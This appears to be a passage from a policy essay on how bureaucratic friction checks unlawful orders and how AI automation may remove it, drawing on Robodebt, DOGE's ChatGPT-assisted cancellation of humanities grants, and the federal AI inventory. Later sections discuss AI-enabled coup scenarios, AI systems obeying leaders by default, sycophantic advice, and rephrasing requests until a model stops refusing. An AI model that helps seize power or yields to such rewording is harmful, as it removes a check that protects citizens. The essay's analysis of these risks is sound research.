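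Officials have obstructed lawful reform. Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948, and the Army kept its quota for Black soldiers until 1950. Clearance also weakened Clinton's order on children's health. Other obstruction is closer to confusion. Pahlka describes a policymaker on a health data programme who had heard that artificial intelligence was risky and told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms". This would have ruled out most of the analysis the programme existed to do, but someone eventually corrected the mistake.

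### Refusing an order and opposing a policy

Kupor's account leaves room for an official who refuses to break the law. Federal News Network's *OPM’s Kupor defends Schedule Policy/Career, as finalization nears* (2026) quotes him as saying that a federal employee's job is to "effect lawful actions" the president has chosen. An employee may disagree, he said, but if disagreement stops her from doing her job, the honourable thing is to resign. Weber said something similar in 1919, but Kupor adds the important word "lawful". Signing a false letter is therefore outside the job he describes, and a grants officer can refuse to do it. Her refusal is also consistent with democracy, because voters elected the Congress that outlawed the retaliation, and she is upholding its law when another elected person breaks it.

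Somebody has to decide whether an order is lawful before a court rules on it. The White House's summary of the June order, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Strips Protections From 8,000 Federal Workers*, lists "subversion of Presidential directives" among the grounds for removal, without limiting this to lawful directives. Officials in the 8,000 reclassified jobs have to take complaints of retaliation to their own agencies instead of the Office of Special Counsel. An official has little protection in refusing an unlawful order if the people who gave it also decide whether she was right to refuse.

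Distinguishing unlawful orders from unwelcome policies also rules out some of friction's apparent successes. Laird obstructed a strike that was apparently lawful, even if it was a terrible idea. The Brazilian officials who said they would secretly undermine a harmful policy may also have had lawful policies in mind, which elected governments are entitled to pursue. A defender of friction who still wants to count Laird's obstruction as a success has to argue that officials should sometimes overrule a president's lawful orders on their own judgment, and then explain why the Army should not have done the same to Truman.

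The British practice of written ministerial directions avoids much of this difficulty when the dispute is about value for money. The official can still raise her concerns, but she cannot block the minister's decision, which is the power that the democratic objection is about.

### Where delay and legal review do better

Delay is easier to justify when nobody can undo the harm it would prevent. Suppose a thirty-day pause on all 1,000 orders does one unit of harm for each lawful order, and an outside check arrives after thirty days on average, as in the earlier model of delay. The pause then does 980 units of harm. It gives the check about a 63% chance of arriving in time, so it stops 12 or 13 of the 20 unlawful orders. The pause is worthwhile only if each of those would have done at least about 78 units of harm.

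If a court can restore the money with interest a year later, few unlawful orders will reach that figure. An order that would kill someone or destroy the only copy of a record could exceed it many times over. Pausing only orders like these would spare the hundreds of others from delay. But delay can also do permanent damage. A family that loses its home while waiting for a flood grant doesn't get it back when the payment arrives, so an official choosing what to delay has to consider the irreversible harm that either acting or waiting could do.

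Legal review should be more selective than general slowness because a lawyer checks whether each order is lawful, while a queue delays all orders alike. Replacing a slow process with a quick legal review would produce the better result in the opening example if it cut the share of lawful orders that fail from 10% to 2% and unlawful orders failed as often as before. Nobody has shown that real reviews perform this well. When one court challenge in three succeeds, many of the losing agencies may have explained a lawful decision badly or skipped a step. Opponents also choose which decisions to challenge, so the success rate is weak evidence about government decisions in general.

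Internal legal review can also approve an abuse, as Ashcroft's department did for years with the surveillance programme. A general delay would have slowed the programme, though probably to no effect while it stayed secret. Review is likely to be more selective than delay when the lawyer can see the whole order and reject it without losing her job. Otherwise, it may approve the worst orders.

### Undoing an abuse

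Friction protects whatever is already in place, even when that is an abuse. If the president in the grant case succeeds and his successor wants to restore the forty grants, the new order has to pass through the same offices. A lawyer has to decide whether the agency can still pay for work that stopped two years ago, and some of the organisations will have laid off the people who did it.

Sometimes this bias towards the status quo helps. In Trump's first term, judges repeatedly rebuked agencies for suspending Obama-era rules without following the required procedures. Bagley mentions an argument by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast that when Democrats in Congress passed the main law on administrative procedure in 1946, they wanted it to protect the New Deal from a future Republican president.

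Bagley thinks the bias favours inaction over the long run. An agency that wants a new rule must complete the whole procedure and defend the result in court, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* it does not have to justify a decision not to enforce a law. In Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions against polluters fell sharply, and the agency moved agents who investigated environmental crimes to the administrator's security detail. Courts could do nothing about either. A later administration can return the agents to investigations, but it may not be able to clean up the pollution that entered rivers in the meantime.

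If the average rule really takes four years, a president who starts repairing one on the first day will finish near the end of the term. Repairs take longer if experienced officials have left and their replacements must go through the hiring process that rejected Cable. Friction slows a successor who follows procedure more than a president who ignored it. If the first president can cancel grants in two days and the successor needs sixty to restore them, friction keeps the grants cancelled for two months.

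## Why might AI remove a check as well as a delay?

AI that does officials' work should make government faster. Several authors argue that it would also make unlawful orders easier to carry out, and their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Governments have needed many people in order to act.
2. Some of those people would refuse an unlawful order, delay it or tell outsiders about it.
3. AI systems can do those people's work.
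4. Unless somebody designs them differently, AI systems will neither refuse nor tell anyone.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

No single author presents the argument this way, and each relies on some steps more than others. If officials would never have resisted, or if the software resists just as they would have, automation gives the president a faster government without removing a check.

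### How much depends on having many people

Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that a sweeping executive order often has no real effect until it changes what public servants do. They wrote while the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, was reportedly running agencies' data through AI programs. They describe the civil service as "ballast" because its size and continuity resist change. Many officials have discretion over how to apply an instruction, and the career officials among them usually outlast the president.

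Rozenshtein adds that even a president who loves policy detail can pay attention to only perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and that people he has never met decide everything else.

Relying on people also limits how much a government can do, even when all of them are willing, because there are only so many of them. Prosecutors and agencies can't pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that enforcers would mostly ignore trivial cases. If software flagged every visa overstay and started proceedings against each person, the total punishment would exceed what Congress intended, even though each case might be legal.

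Some orders require little or no work from officials, so AI can't remove a check on them by automating that work. Trump dismissed Comey by himself, for example, and prosecutors complied with the TikTok orders by doing nothing.

### Getting rid of resistance without AI

Officials have sometimes resisted, mostly when they had support and could see what an order was for. But a president can remove or bypass officials who resist without using AI. Trump made 8,000 senior officials dismissible at will, and Bolsonaro worked around protected civil servants without dismissing them. If personnel policy has already suppressed most resistance, automation can reduce it only a little further. In the earlier illustration, there was a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent officials would refuse. If threats and dismissals cut each official's chance of refusing from 5% to 1%, the chance of at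 least one refusal falls to 18% without any automation.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that Trump's purge might be the last time a president needs to replace people to change what the government does. Swapping one AI system for another, or changing its rules, is much simpler than dismissing and replacing tens of thousands of people. An administration could make an automated welfare programme favour one group by editing its prompt, the written instructions that steer the system.

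Purges are also easier to notice and resist than edits to an AI system's prompt. A dismissed official knows what she refused to do and can sue, and her successor may refuse as well, as Walters did. When an office edits a prompt, no official is dismissed, and perhaps nobody outside the office will notice. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI is the only threat to officials' independence than against the claim that AI adds to the threat. Purges and automation also make each other easier, since an agency that has lost many of its staff has a good reason to automate, and one that has automated can keep working with fewer people.

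### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein imagines a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", that has learned the president's preferences from his speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run memos and recommendations through it to see whether they fit those preferences, and staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions so that he could correct it. The president could then have an "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic labels without having thought about them.

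In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Goldsmith from December 2025, Rozenshtein described two ways this could work. In one, officials must clear their decisions with an "oracle" before acting. In the other, software makes the decisions itself, starting with routine rulings on benefits, immigration and import fees. He guessed that such rulings make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume, though not by importance.

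Every official would keep her job under the oracle, but she would find it hard to misunderstand the president or to claim that she had. The oracle would also add friction for officials who want to depart from his wishes, and only for them. If the programme official in the grant case wanted to report that the files contain no grounds for cancelling anything, she might first have to get her memo past the oracle.

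Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn Trump's preferences, since they change. He pointed to the 2025 military strikes on boats near Venezuela. Trump said he would not have wanted a second strike on one of the boats, but Rozenshtein thought Trump would have ordered it if the decision had been his. Goldsmith also thought that deliberation between agencies brings out facts a president doesn't know, and that the government probably lacks the competence to build such a model in three to five years.

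Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to represent the president better than his current staff do. He agreed that total control was unlikely that soon, but thought a government could easily score every asylum application to suit the president. He said a 10% more powerful executive would still be a very big deal. This claim is considerably weaker than the "complete, centralized control" he spoke of in his lecture. It is also easier to believe, and it is enough for the argument, because AI only has to replace or constrain some of the people who would have resisted. But the check that AI removes may then be small too.

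### Information that travels up to the president

DiNapoli, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, accepts in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that AI could concentrate presidential power but thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli is less concerned with copies of the president's views spreading down through the agencies than with information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. The president would consult a central interface backed by separate AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), perhaps one for each department. These agents would draw on classified and unclassified data.

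A president with DiNapoli's model could ask for a second opinion on a Pentagon logistics study the same afternoon. Such a model would weaken the information advantage that Weber described and Laird used to stall the strike on North Korea.

The two versions would mainly affect different officials. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that an oracle would be least useful in the president's own office and most useful in the "deepest, darkest corners" of the bureaucracy. It would therefore mostly affect the quiet resistance of junior officials, which has left few records. Laird, Shultz and McGahn, whose refusals are known, were all near the top. DiNapoli's model would weaken advisers like them, but only by reducing their control over information. Nixon would still have needed somebody to restart the surveillance flights that Laird had halted.

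DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a model. Most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind a president. The Constitution's limits on searches would still apply, and the Presidential Records Act might require him to keep his prompts and the answers. It is less clear whether a president may defer to a model so completely that he stops exercising his own judgment, or whether AI agents that in effect replaced members of the Cabinet would count as "Officers of the United States". DiNapoli also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, which might have led a model to tell Nixon that the strike was an excellent idea.

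He calls the model inevitable mainly because company executives and federal employees already use AI in their work. This shows that a president will be tempted to do the same, but many presidents have disliked reading briefings, and some might not use a system that produces more of them.

### Helping officials or replacing the institution

Livermore, in The Regulatory Review, focuses more on the places where officials disagree than on the president. He uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support administration inside human institutions, where people still argue and push back. In an "algoarchy", those places of resistance are gone, and decisions made at the top are carried out directly. He thinks this makes the state more powerful and gives fewer people control of that power.

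Livermore argues, contrary to standard principal-agent theory, that even an elected leader in a liberal democracy should meet resistance from government institutions. He says that in an automated system "there is no one to persuade", and that the only way to change an outcome is to rewrite the algorithm.

Livermore doesn't oppose all automation. His main example is Albania, whose government announced that an AI avatar would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks the plan may be defensible, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognised problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical exercise. But he adds that officials sometimes use contracts to bring new communities into politics or to build alliances against the governing coalition, and that software might not distinguish this from an official steering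 a contract to his cousin. Many people would call both corruption. Livermore is willing to tolerate some of this conduct for the sake of dispersed power, and a reader who is less willing will find fewer cases where automation does harm.

His distinction also leaves many cases in between, where it would be hard to say which of his two words applied. For example, an agency could keep all its officials and meetings while AI did most of the reading and writing.

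### The grant order with AI doing the work

Which tasks the software does matters more than how much of it an agency buys. Suppose that when people do all the work, the order to cancel forty grants takes 60 days: 9 for the list, 14 for legal review, 23 for clearance, and 14 to stop the payments and send the letters. Three people know about the order at the start, and the four stages add 3, 2, 18 and 4 more, for a total of 30. As in the earlier examples, each person has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, and once outsiders know, an outside check such as a court takes 30 days on average to intervene. Suppose also that the software follows its instructions and doesn't alert outsiders.

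| Work that AI does | People who know | Days | Chance that someone tells an outsider | Chance that a check then arrives in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 45% | 86% | 39% |
| Drafting | 27 | 51 | 42% | 82% | 34% |
| Drafting and review | 7 | 14 | 13% | 37% | 5% |
| Drafting, review and execution | 3 | 1 | 6% | 3% | 0.2% |

The figures are invented, leave out refusals, and are based on the assumption that any leak happens on the first day. They still show that automating a step removes more protection when the step involves more people and takes more days. In this agency, legal review and clearance account for most of the people and days, so automating the list removes little protection compared with automating review.

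When AI only drafts, it replaces the programme official, but the lawyer, the clearance offices, the budget officer and the grants officer all remain. The objection that drafting software leaves the deciding officials in place is therefore mostly right. The deputy also has to type the real rule ("organisations that criticised the president") himself, so he creates the written evidence that the programme official would otherwise have had to create.

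Even so, AI drafting changes what those officials see. A model that has read every file can find something wrong with each of the forty grants, such as a late report or an overspent travel budget, and write a separate letter for each with a different respectable reason. Walters refused because he could read the names and see what the list was for. A grants officer who receives these letters one at a time, among two hundred honest ones, may have no reason to be suspicious. Her job is also becoming more like that of Livermore's worker in a cubicle clicking "approve".

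When AI also reviews the order, it replaces the lawyer who would have asked about the ground for cancellation. An AI reviewer might spot the retaliation at once, but if it reports only to the deputy, he can reword his request and try again without any lawyer knowing. The agency also loses objections that have nothing to do with free speech. Nobody in the press office asks how to explain the cancellations, and nobody mentions that one grantee is in the district of a powerful committee chair.

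When AI also executes the order, no budget officer can insist on a signed authorisation, and no grants officer can refuse to sign. The forty organisations learn of the cancellations when their money stops. By then, a judge may still order the government to pay them, but she can no longer prevent the cancellations.

### What AI systems do by default

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter's research agenda in Lawfare lists four risks of AI in the executive branch: less resistance to orders, less exposure of scandals, action too fast for courts to stop, and difficulty tracing harmful acts to the government. The first two depend on how the systems behave. O'Keefe and his co-authors see no reason to expect AI systems to share officials' incentives to resist by default. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect governments to get systems optimised for obedience. They also expect the systems to be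 designed to keep government secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial jobs.

Rozenshtein is one of the three, so the agenda and his lecture don't independently support each other. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar view by considering rulers' incentives. They argue that rulers have a reason to prefer AI systems to officials because the systems, if a government can control them, don't take bribes, build up power of their own or challenge authority out of conviction.

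At least one developer says it wants its AI to refuse some requests from those in power. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic likewise argues that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. The company therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The document states what the company hopes for, and only tests can establish whether its models behave that way. It also leaves all but the most severe cases to the model's judgment, so Claude might agree to cancel forty grants because this may look like ordinary administration.

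Government buyers can also influence what an AI system refuses to do. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a draft contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose. The system could not refuse to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier wouldn't have to retrain its model. Read literally, the draft doesn't oblige a model to help with an unlawful order. But a developer's rule against helping people seize power is a policy, and the government could call it discretionary if no statute contains the same rule.

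Suppliers also have to consider whether the government will keep buying from them. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that shortly before the draft appeared, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use its model for "all lawful purposes". An administration can replace a supplier much as it replaces an official. Schneier and Sanders had warned a year earlier that the few companies that decide how the main models behave are vulnerable to such pressure and have reasons to seek political favour.

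The premise that AI will obey is therefore much stronger as a prediction about what governments will buy if no law stops them than as a claim about the technology, which doesn't make obedience inevitable.

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why anyone should speak of dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein answered that this argument relies heavily on the assumption that the law does constrain the AI. Some scholars want to build law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders them to, but he said it was far from obvious how to do so. An official who refuses an order can also call a reporter, but even an AI agent that refused reliably might tell nobody, because disclosure would have to be designed separately.

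Replacing twenty officials with twenty copies of one model also changes the chance that an order is refused. If each of twenty independent officials has a 5% chance of refusing a particular order, the chance that at least one refuses is 64%. If there is a 5% chance that the model is of a kind that would refuse, and all the copies behave alike, the chance of any refusal is only 5%. But if the model does refuse, every copy refuses, and the leader can't find a willing one by asking around. The check therefore depends entirely on how one company designed the model and what the government asked it to change. A model's answer might also depend on how the request is worded. A deputy could then rephrase the order until the model complied, and each attempt would take a few seconds.

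### Staff and soldiers loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most extreme version of the argument. It describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the report was published, surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, political strategy and hacking. Leaders could then replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal only to them.

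In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will run throughout the executive branch, put his directives first and make only minimal checks that it is acting legally. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. Forethought is most concerned about automating the military, but it also singles out civilian bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

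Forethought expects pressure to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms, especially in the armed forces, and doesn't claim that the systems will be loyal to a leader by default. But it gives three reasons why they might be. Leaders have the authority to push for loyalty, a crisis could rush deployment, and, even if everybody involved means well, it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

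Kulveit and his co-authors argue that soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders and because they belong to the population it governs. If the government harms that population too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

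Forethought's scenarios are invented, and they need far more capable AI than Rozenshtein's asylum scoring does. If such AI existed, the rest of the argument would be strongest for coups, which have always needed people to carry them out. Although a court can restore a grant a year later, it can do little about a coup that has already succeeded, so soldiers who refuse may be the last check. A leader would not have to automate the whole army either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

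### What might fill the gap

The argument holds as long as whatever replaces officials' resistance is weaker, even if it makes up for part of the loss.

Courts are the obvious candidate for an outside check, but speed makes it harder for them to act in time. When AI does everything in the grant example, an outside check has about a 3% chance of arriving in time, even if outsiders know from the start. It could also be hard to tell who is responsible. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter give the example of an AI system that hacks a rival politician without revealing that it belongs to the government, in which case the politician might not know whom to sue.

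Software can also leave a better record than people do, which counts against their worry about exposure. GSA's draft would require AI systems to summarise the steps between a request and its result and make them available in an audit trail. The log would then contain the deputy's honest rule word for word, which is better evidence than most officials leave. But the agency would hold that log, and recording the rule there wouldn't alert a journalist, as an official might. Somebody with the power to demand the log would have to know that there was something to look for, and it would show only what had already happened.

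Written procedures may survive if AI takes over the work, but they may not be much of a check. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that as agencies grew too complicated for courts and Congress to understand, the law replaced oversight of substance with review of procedure, and that the accumulated requirements have made government rigid without ensuring democratic control. If he is right, automation could remove the people and leave the procedures, which were the weakest check. Congress and the courts could use AI to keep up, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter think the executive is better placed to benefit than a divided legislature because it has one leader and more tasks to automate.

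Whether better AI could replace officials' resistance depends on why that resistance was valuable. If its value lies in stopping unlawful orders, a reliable law-following AI could in principle do that better than frightened people who see one file at a time. Livermore also values resistance to hasty and ill-considered orders, including lawful ones, so he thinks even the best algorithms can't replace institutions where people argue and reconsider. For example, a law-following AI could have refused to cancel the forty grants, but it would have had no reason to stop the strike on North Korea.

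## How much friction has automation removed from government so far?

The best-documented case of software removing a human check is Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that began in 2015 and used no generative AI. United States agencies now report thousands of AI uses, but the common ones summarise text, find patterns in data or answer questions, and most of these probably leave an official in charge. In at least one case that went further, staff of DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting group, used ChatGPT in 2025 to help pick grants to cancel. A federal court later ruled the cancellations unconstitutional.

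As in the grant example, how much friction automation removes depends largely on which job the software takes over. If it drafts an official's letters, the official can still object, but if it decides cases and carries out its decisions, a letter may go out before anyone has seen the case. Albania's plan for an AI avatar to award contracts would automate deciding, and Robodebt automated both deciding and executing.

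### Robodebt

Australia bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. For some years the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. A mismatch could mean an overpayment or just a difference in dates, so a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces this account from the overview of a royal commission's report. The commission was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

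Robodebt dropped the officer's enquiries. When the software found a mismatch, the recipient had to explain it online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the tax office's figure, the software spread her earnings evenly over the period her employer had declared, which was often the whole year. If that put her over the income limit in any fortnight, the department demanded money back and often added a 10% penalty.

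Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The software would average her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and calculate that she had earned A$13,000 while on benefit without reporting it. She would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

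The department tried the online system on about 1,000 people, then released it fully in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and reviewing them at the old rate would have taken about 43 years. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the system.

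### The legal advice on Robodebt

People inside the government had objected before the software existed. When Human Services first suggested the scheme in late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff there warned that the debts might be wrong. An acting director at Social Services wrote in an email that his side would not support the proposal because it was flawed, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. At Human Services, an assistant director was uneasy that nobody had tested it with lawyers or outsiders. Her director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

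The warning reached Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, in a February 2015 memo from officials saying that the scheme would need new legislation. He signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the changes. By 3 March officials had a draft for Cabinet that said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March. Nobody had answered the lawyers' objection, and ministers reading the draft could not have known about it.

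The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

By early 2017 the press was running many stories about wrong debts, and Human Services paused the online system to fix it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and asked about the law. A Social Services lawyer then wrote new advice that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they handed it over with the untrue explanation that the scheme had changed since. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally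 misled him. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules matched the legislation, and for the next two years ministers cited his report against anyone who said otherwise.

Other reviewers also got the law right but had no more effect. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so few people could notice the pattern. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* adds that the two departments failed to share their legal advice, which left the attorney-general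 without oversight of the dispute for much of the scheme.

Two lawsuits in the Federal Court ended the scheme. Human Services avoided a ruling in the first by recalculating the applicant's debt to zero, but its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, more than three years after the scheme's full release, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled the second lawsuit and later promised refunds.

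In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, the class action that followed, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation and noted many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation go to Cabinet with the proposal, and that departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft. According to the anti-corruption investigators, the government has since made the changes to the budget process.

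### Whether people would have stopped Robodebt

People, rather than software, were to blame for most of this. They wrote the misleading proposal, supplied the weak advice and ignored the tribunal. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes on "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers". She was describing an eager bureaucracy, nearly the opposite of the one defenders of friction have in mind.

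The compliance officers probably would not have refused either. In 2015, before the online system was ready, the department ran a pilot and then a manual version in which staff applied the unlawful method by hand, still relying on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. Some staff complained, and The Mandarin reports that they felt silenced and that some left the public service.

The old procedure protected people even when officers had no view on whether averaging was legal. An officer who asked an employer for pay records would usually have found out that the woman in the example stopped work in December. Officers could also get through only so many files. Averaging incomes at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, they would have reached fewer than 90,000 files from July 2015 to November 2019, while the automated scheme reached about 433,000 people. The department could have hired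 more officers, but at the old pace it would have needed about fifty times as many to match 20,000 notices a week.

Robodebt removed staff enquiries and a limit on the volume of cases. There is little sign that it removed refusals by staff, which is the loss that worries people who write about unlawful orders.

### The federal AI inventory

The United States has nothing as well documented, but in April 2026 its Office of Management and Budget released an inventory of 3,611 AI uses, active or planned, at 56 federal agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) states that the number had more than doubled from 1,757 a year earlier, while Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) puts the growth at 70%. The two articles probably used different totals for the previous year, since CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report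 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 uses for 2024, and 3,611 is 69% more than that.

Only about half the entries describe something that exists. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies have deployed or are piloting. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report their uses, and other agencies can leave out anything to do with national security, so the list doesn't cover some of the places where an unlawful order could do the most damage.

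The total is a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises, accounts for 102 entries. A chatbot that answers staff questions about leave counts as one use, as does a system that helps decide which prisoners go to high security. The examples in the table come from Sanders and Schneier's reading of the inventory.

| Agency and use | Job the software does | What happens to the official |
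|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection: translation when no interpreter is free | Translating | The officer stays and can talk to more people |
| An office in the health department: flagging grant applications that don't fit the administration's ideology | Reviewing | Unclear: it depends on who reads the flags and whether they can overrule them |
| Bureau of Prisons (in development): predicting misconduct by new inmates | Helping to decide on security levels | Probably little change, since prisons have used statistical scores for decades |
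| Department of Veterans Affairs (in development): estimating suicide risk from calls to a crisis line | Advising | Unclear, though the aim is to get help to callers |
| Department of Energy (in testing): responding to safety incidents in nuclear reactors | Executing | Probably little change, since automatic control of reactors is already common |

The health department's grant screening is the one most like Robodebt or the imaginary order to cancel grants. If a programme officer still reads every application, the flags give her another opinion to consider. If she reads only the applications the software has passed, she never sees the ones it flagged and can't contest those decisions. The inventory entry could describe either arrangement, and Sanders and Schneier complain that the descriptions are typically one sentence long. They also point out that some of the worry about this system is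 about the policy it enforces, which agencies would have to follow with or without AI.

Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact". Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) describes these as uses that can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. The label is not much help in finding automated decisions. Veterans Affairs applied it to 215 uses, including a call-centre voice bot and a tool that summarises clinical data. But the grant screening, crisis line and reactor examples in the table don't carry it.

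Software that executes decisions at scale hasn't always displaced anyone. Rozenshtein mentions that the federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year. Officials never approved those blocks one at a time, and could not have done so.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The imaginary grant order has a real counterpart at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars and writers. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. In April the agency told grantees that it had cancelled their grants. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm's summary, says that people working for DOGE had used AI to mark grants as related to DEI based on words such as "history", "culture" and "identity". Such words must apply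 to much of the work the NEH funds.

At the NEH, outsiders made the list with a chatbot, whereas in the imaginary case a programme official had to make it and could take nine days. The people who knew the NEH grants lost their best chance to say that the list made no sense. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, the judge in the later lawsuit remarked on how little the DOGE staff understood about the grants.

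A human official still formally took the last step. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reports that Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, sent the letters. But Judge Colleen McMahon found that DOGE had carried out the terminations, "not the NEH Chairperson or anyone else at NEH". McDonald's name on the letters was what Livermore calls formal human control.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. DOGE's staff could have found the word "identity" with an ordinary search, and the administration had already put outsiders in charge of the cuts, which would have weakened the agency's staff whatever tools the outsiders used. ChatGPT probably helped mainly by letting people who didn't understand the grants sort a large number of them without asking anyone who did.

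McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the grant terminations violated the First and Fifth Amendments and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the terminations covered more than $100 million and that she called the case "a textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination. The government had tried to put some of the responsibility on ChatGPT, but she answered that the software was the government's "chosen instrument" and that using AI did not excuse the conduct.

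Her decision bears on the fear that nobody will be able to trace an AI system's actions to the people who ordered them. In this case, tracing them was fairly easy. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the lead DOGE investigators admitted in depositions that they had used ChatGPT. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, describes a spreadsheet released by the court that rated each grant's "DEI involvement" as high, medium, low or not applicable. But the spreadsheet came out in March 2026, eleven months after the letters. The later ruling made the government withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. A scholar who had hired an assistant counting on the grant would have had to find another way to pay her for more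 than a year.

### How much time and money AI has saved

Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, an opinion essay critical of the administration, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" with which DOGE intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Software can quickly read that many rules, which would take a large staff years.

After picking a rule to repeal, an agency normally still has to follow the same procedure it used to make the rule, with public notice and comment, which takes about four years on average. If the software saved six months of reading at the beginning, the repeal would still take three and a half years. AI could shorten the rest too, by drafting the notices and sorting the comments. An administration might also skip the procedure, but then its decision to break the rules would have removed the check, and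 that decision doesn't require software.

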